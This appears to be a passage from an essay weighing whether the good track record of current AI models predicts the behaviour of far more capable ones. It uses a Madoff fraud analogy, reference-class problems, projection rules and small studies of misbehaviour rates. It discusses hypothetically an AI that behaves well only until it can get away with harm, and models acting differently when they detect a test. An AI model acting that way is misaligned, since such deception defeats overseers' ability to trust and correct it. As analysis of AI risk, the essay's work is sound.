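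An AI system's good behaviour could likewise have more than one explanation. Training may have given it aims that lead it to behave well in every situation, or it may behave well only because it cannot yet get away with behaving badly, and will stop once it can. Today's models would behave well in either case, so observing that they do does not favour either explanation. Developers also train models not to say alarming things, which removes one sign that might have distinguished the two.

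On this view, someone who expects the record to continue must assume that greater capability will not change the behaviour, and the record of less capable systems does not show that. It is also unfair to object that the pessimists cannot say when the behaviour will change. A client who suspected Madoff in 2005 could not have named the month the fund would collapse. The claim that it would never collapse was easier to refute than the claim that it would collapse at some point, but that did not make it more likely to be true.

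One objection to the fraud comparison is that few serious optimists argue only from the fact that AI has caused no catastrophe yet. They also point to how training shapes a model's behaviour and to the faults that developers have corrected. This objection seems right to me. Some people in public debate do argue from the record alone, and the comparison shows why that argument fails, but arguments about how training works need a separate answer.

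Others reply that a good empiricist would never have looked only at Madoff's payments, because experience also shows that most people who promise high, steady profits turn out to be frauds. But then we have to choose what to compare a case with. Madoff's past payments suggested that he would keep paying, while the history of similar funds suggested fraud. We could compare a future AI system with earlier AI models, with other new technologies, or with people who gained power over others, and these comparisons lead to very different forecasts. The choice depends on which similarities matter, as it does with green and grue emeralds.

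A further reply is that simple rules of projection often work. Laplace's rule does well when the cases are a random sample. Another rule says that a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, much like Littlewood and Strigini's result for a system that has run without failure. But these rules assume that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. This is reasonable for the same model next week, if its use stays the same. A much more capable model is a different system, and the two sides disagree about whether it will behave like the old ones.

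The record is still strong evidence against the idea that AI models of every level of ability behave badly, which was a real possibility before anyone had built them. To conclude more, we need evidence from situations where the competing explanations predict different behaviour, such as when models have a real opportunity to do harm and see no sign of a test.

Sheahan and Carroll provide a little evidence on whether models' everyday behaviour is related to their behaviour when more is at stake. They had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke deception and other serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of 55 pairs were in the same order. Everyday behaviour may predict how models act when the stakes are high, or Petri's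 overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. The researchers do not know which. In either case, the result does not show how a model far more capable than those 11 would behave.

We can also check whether misbehaviour rises or falls from one model to the next. In OpenAI's data, help with non-violent crime fell with every release, from 31 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 11 for GPT-5.4. Hateful content rose from 11 to 38, fell to 18, then rose to 39. The two categories show no single trend to extend. Even if they did, all four models came out within about seven months of one another, and the dispute is about much later systems.
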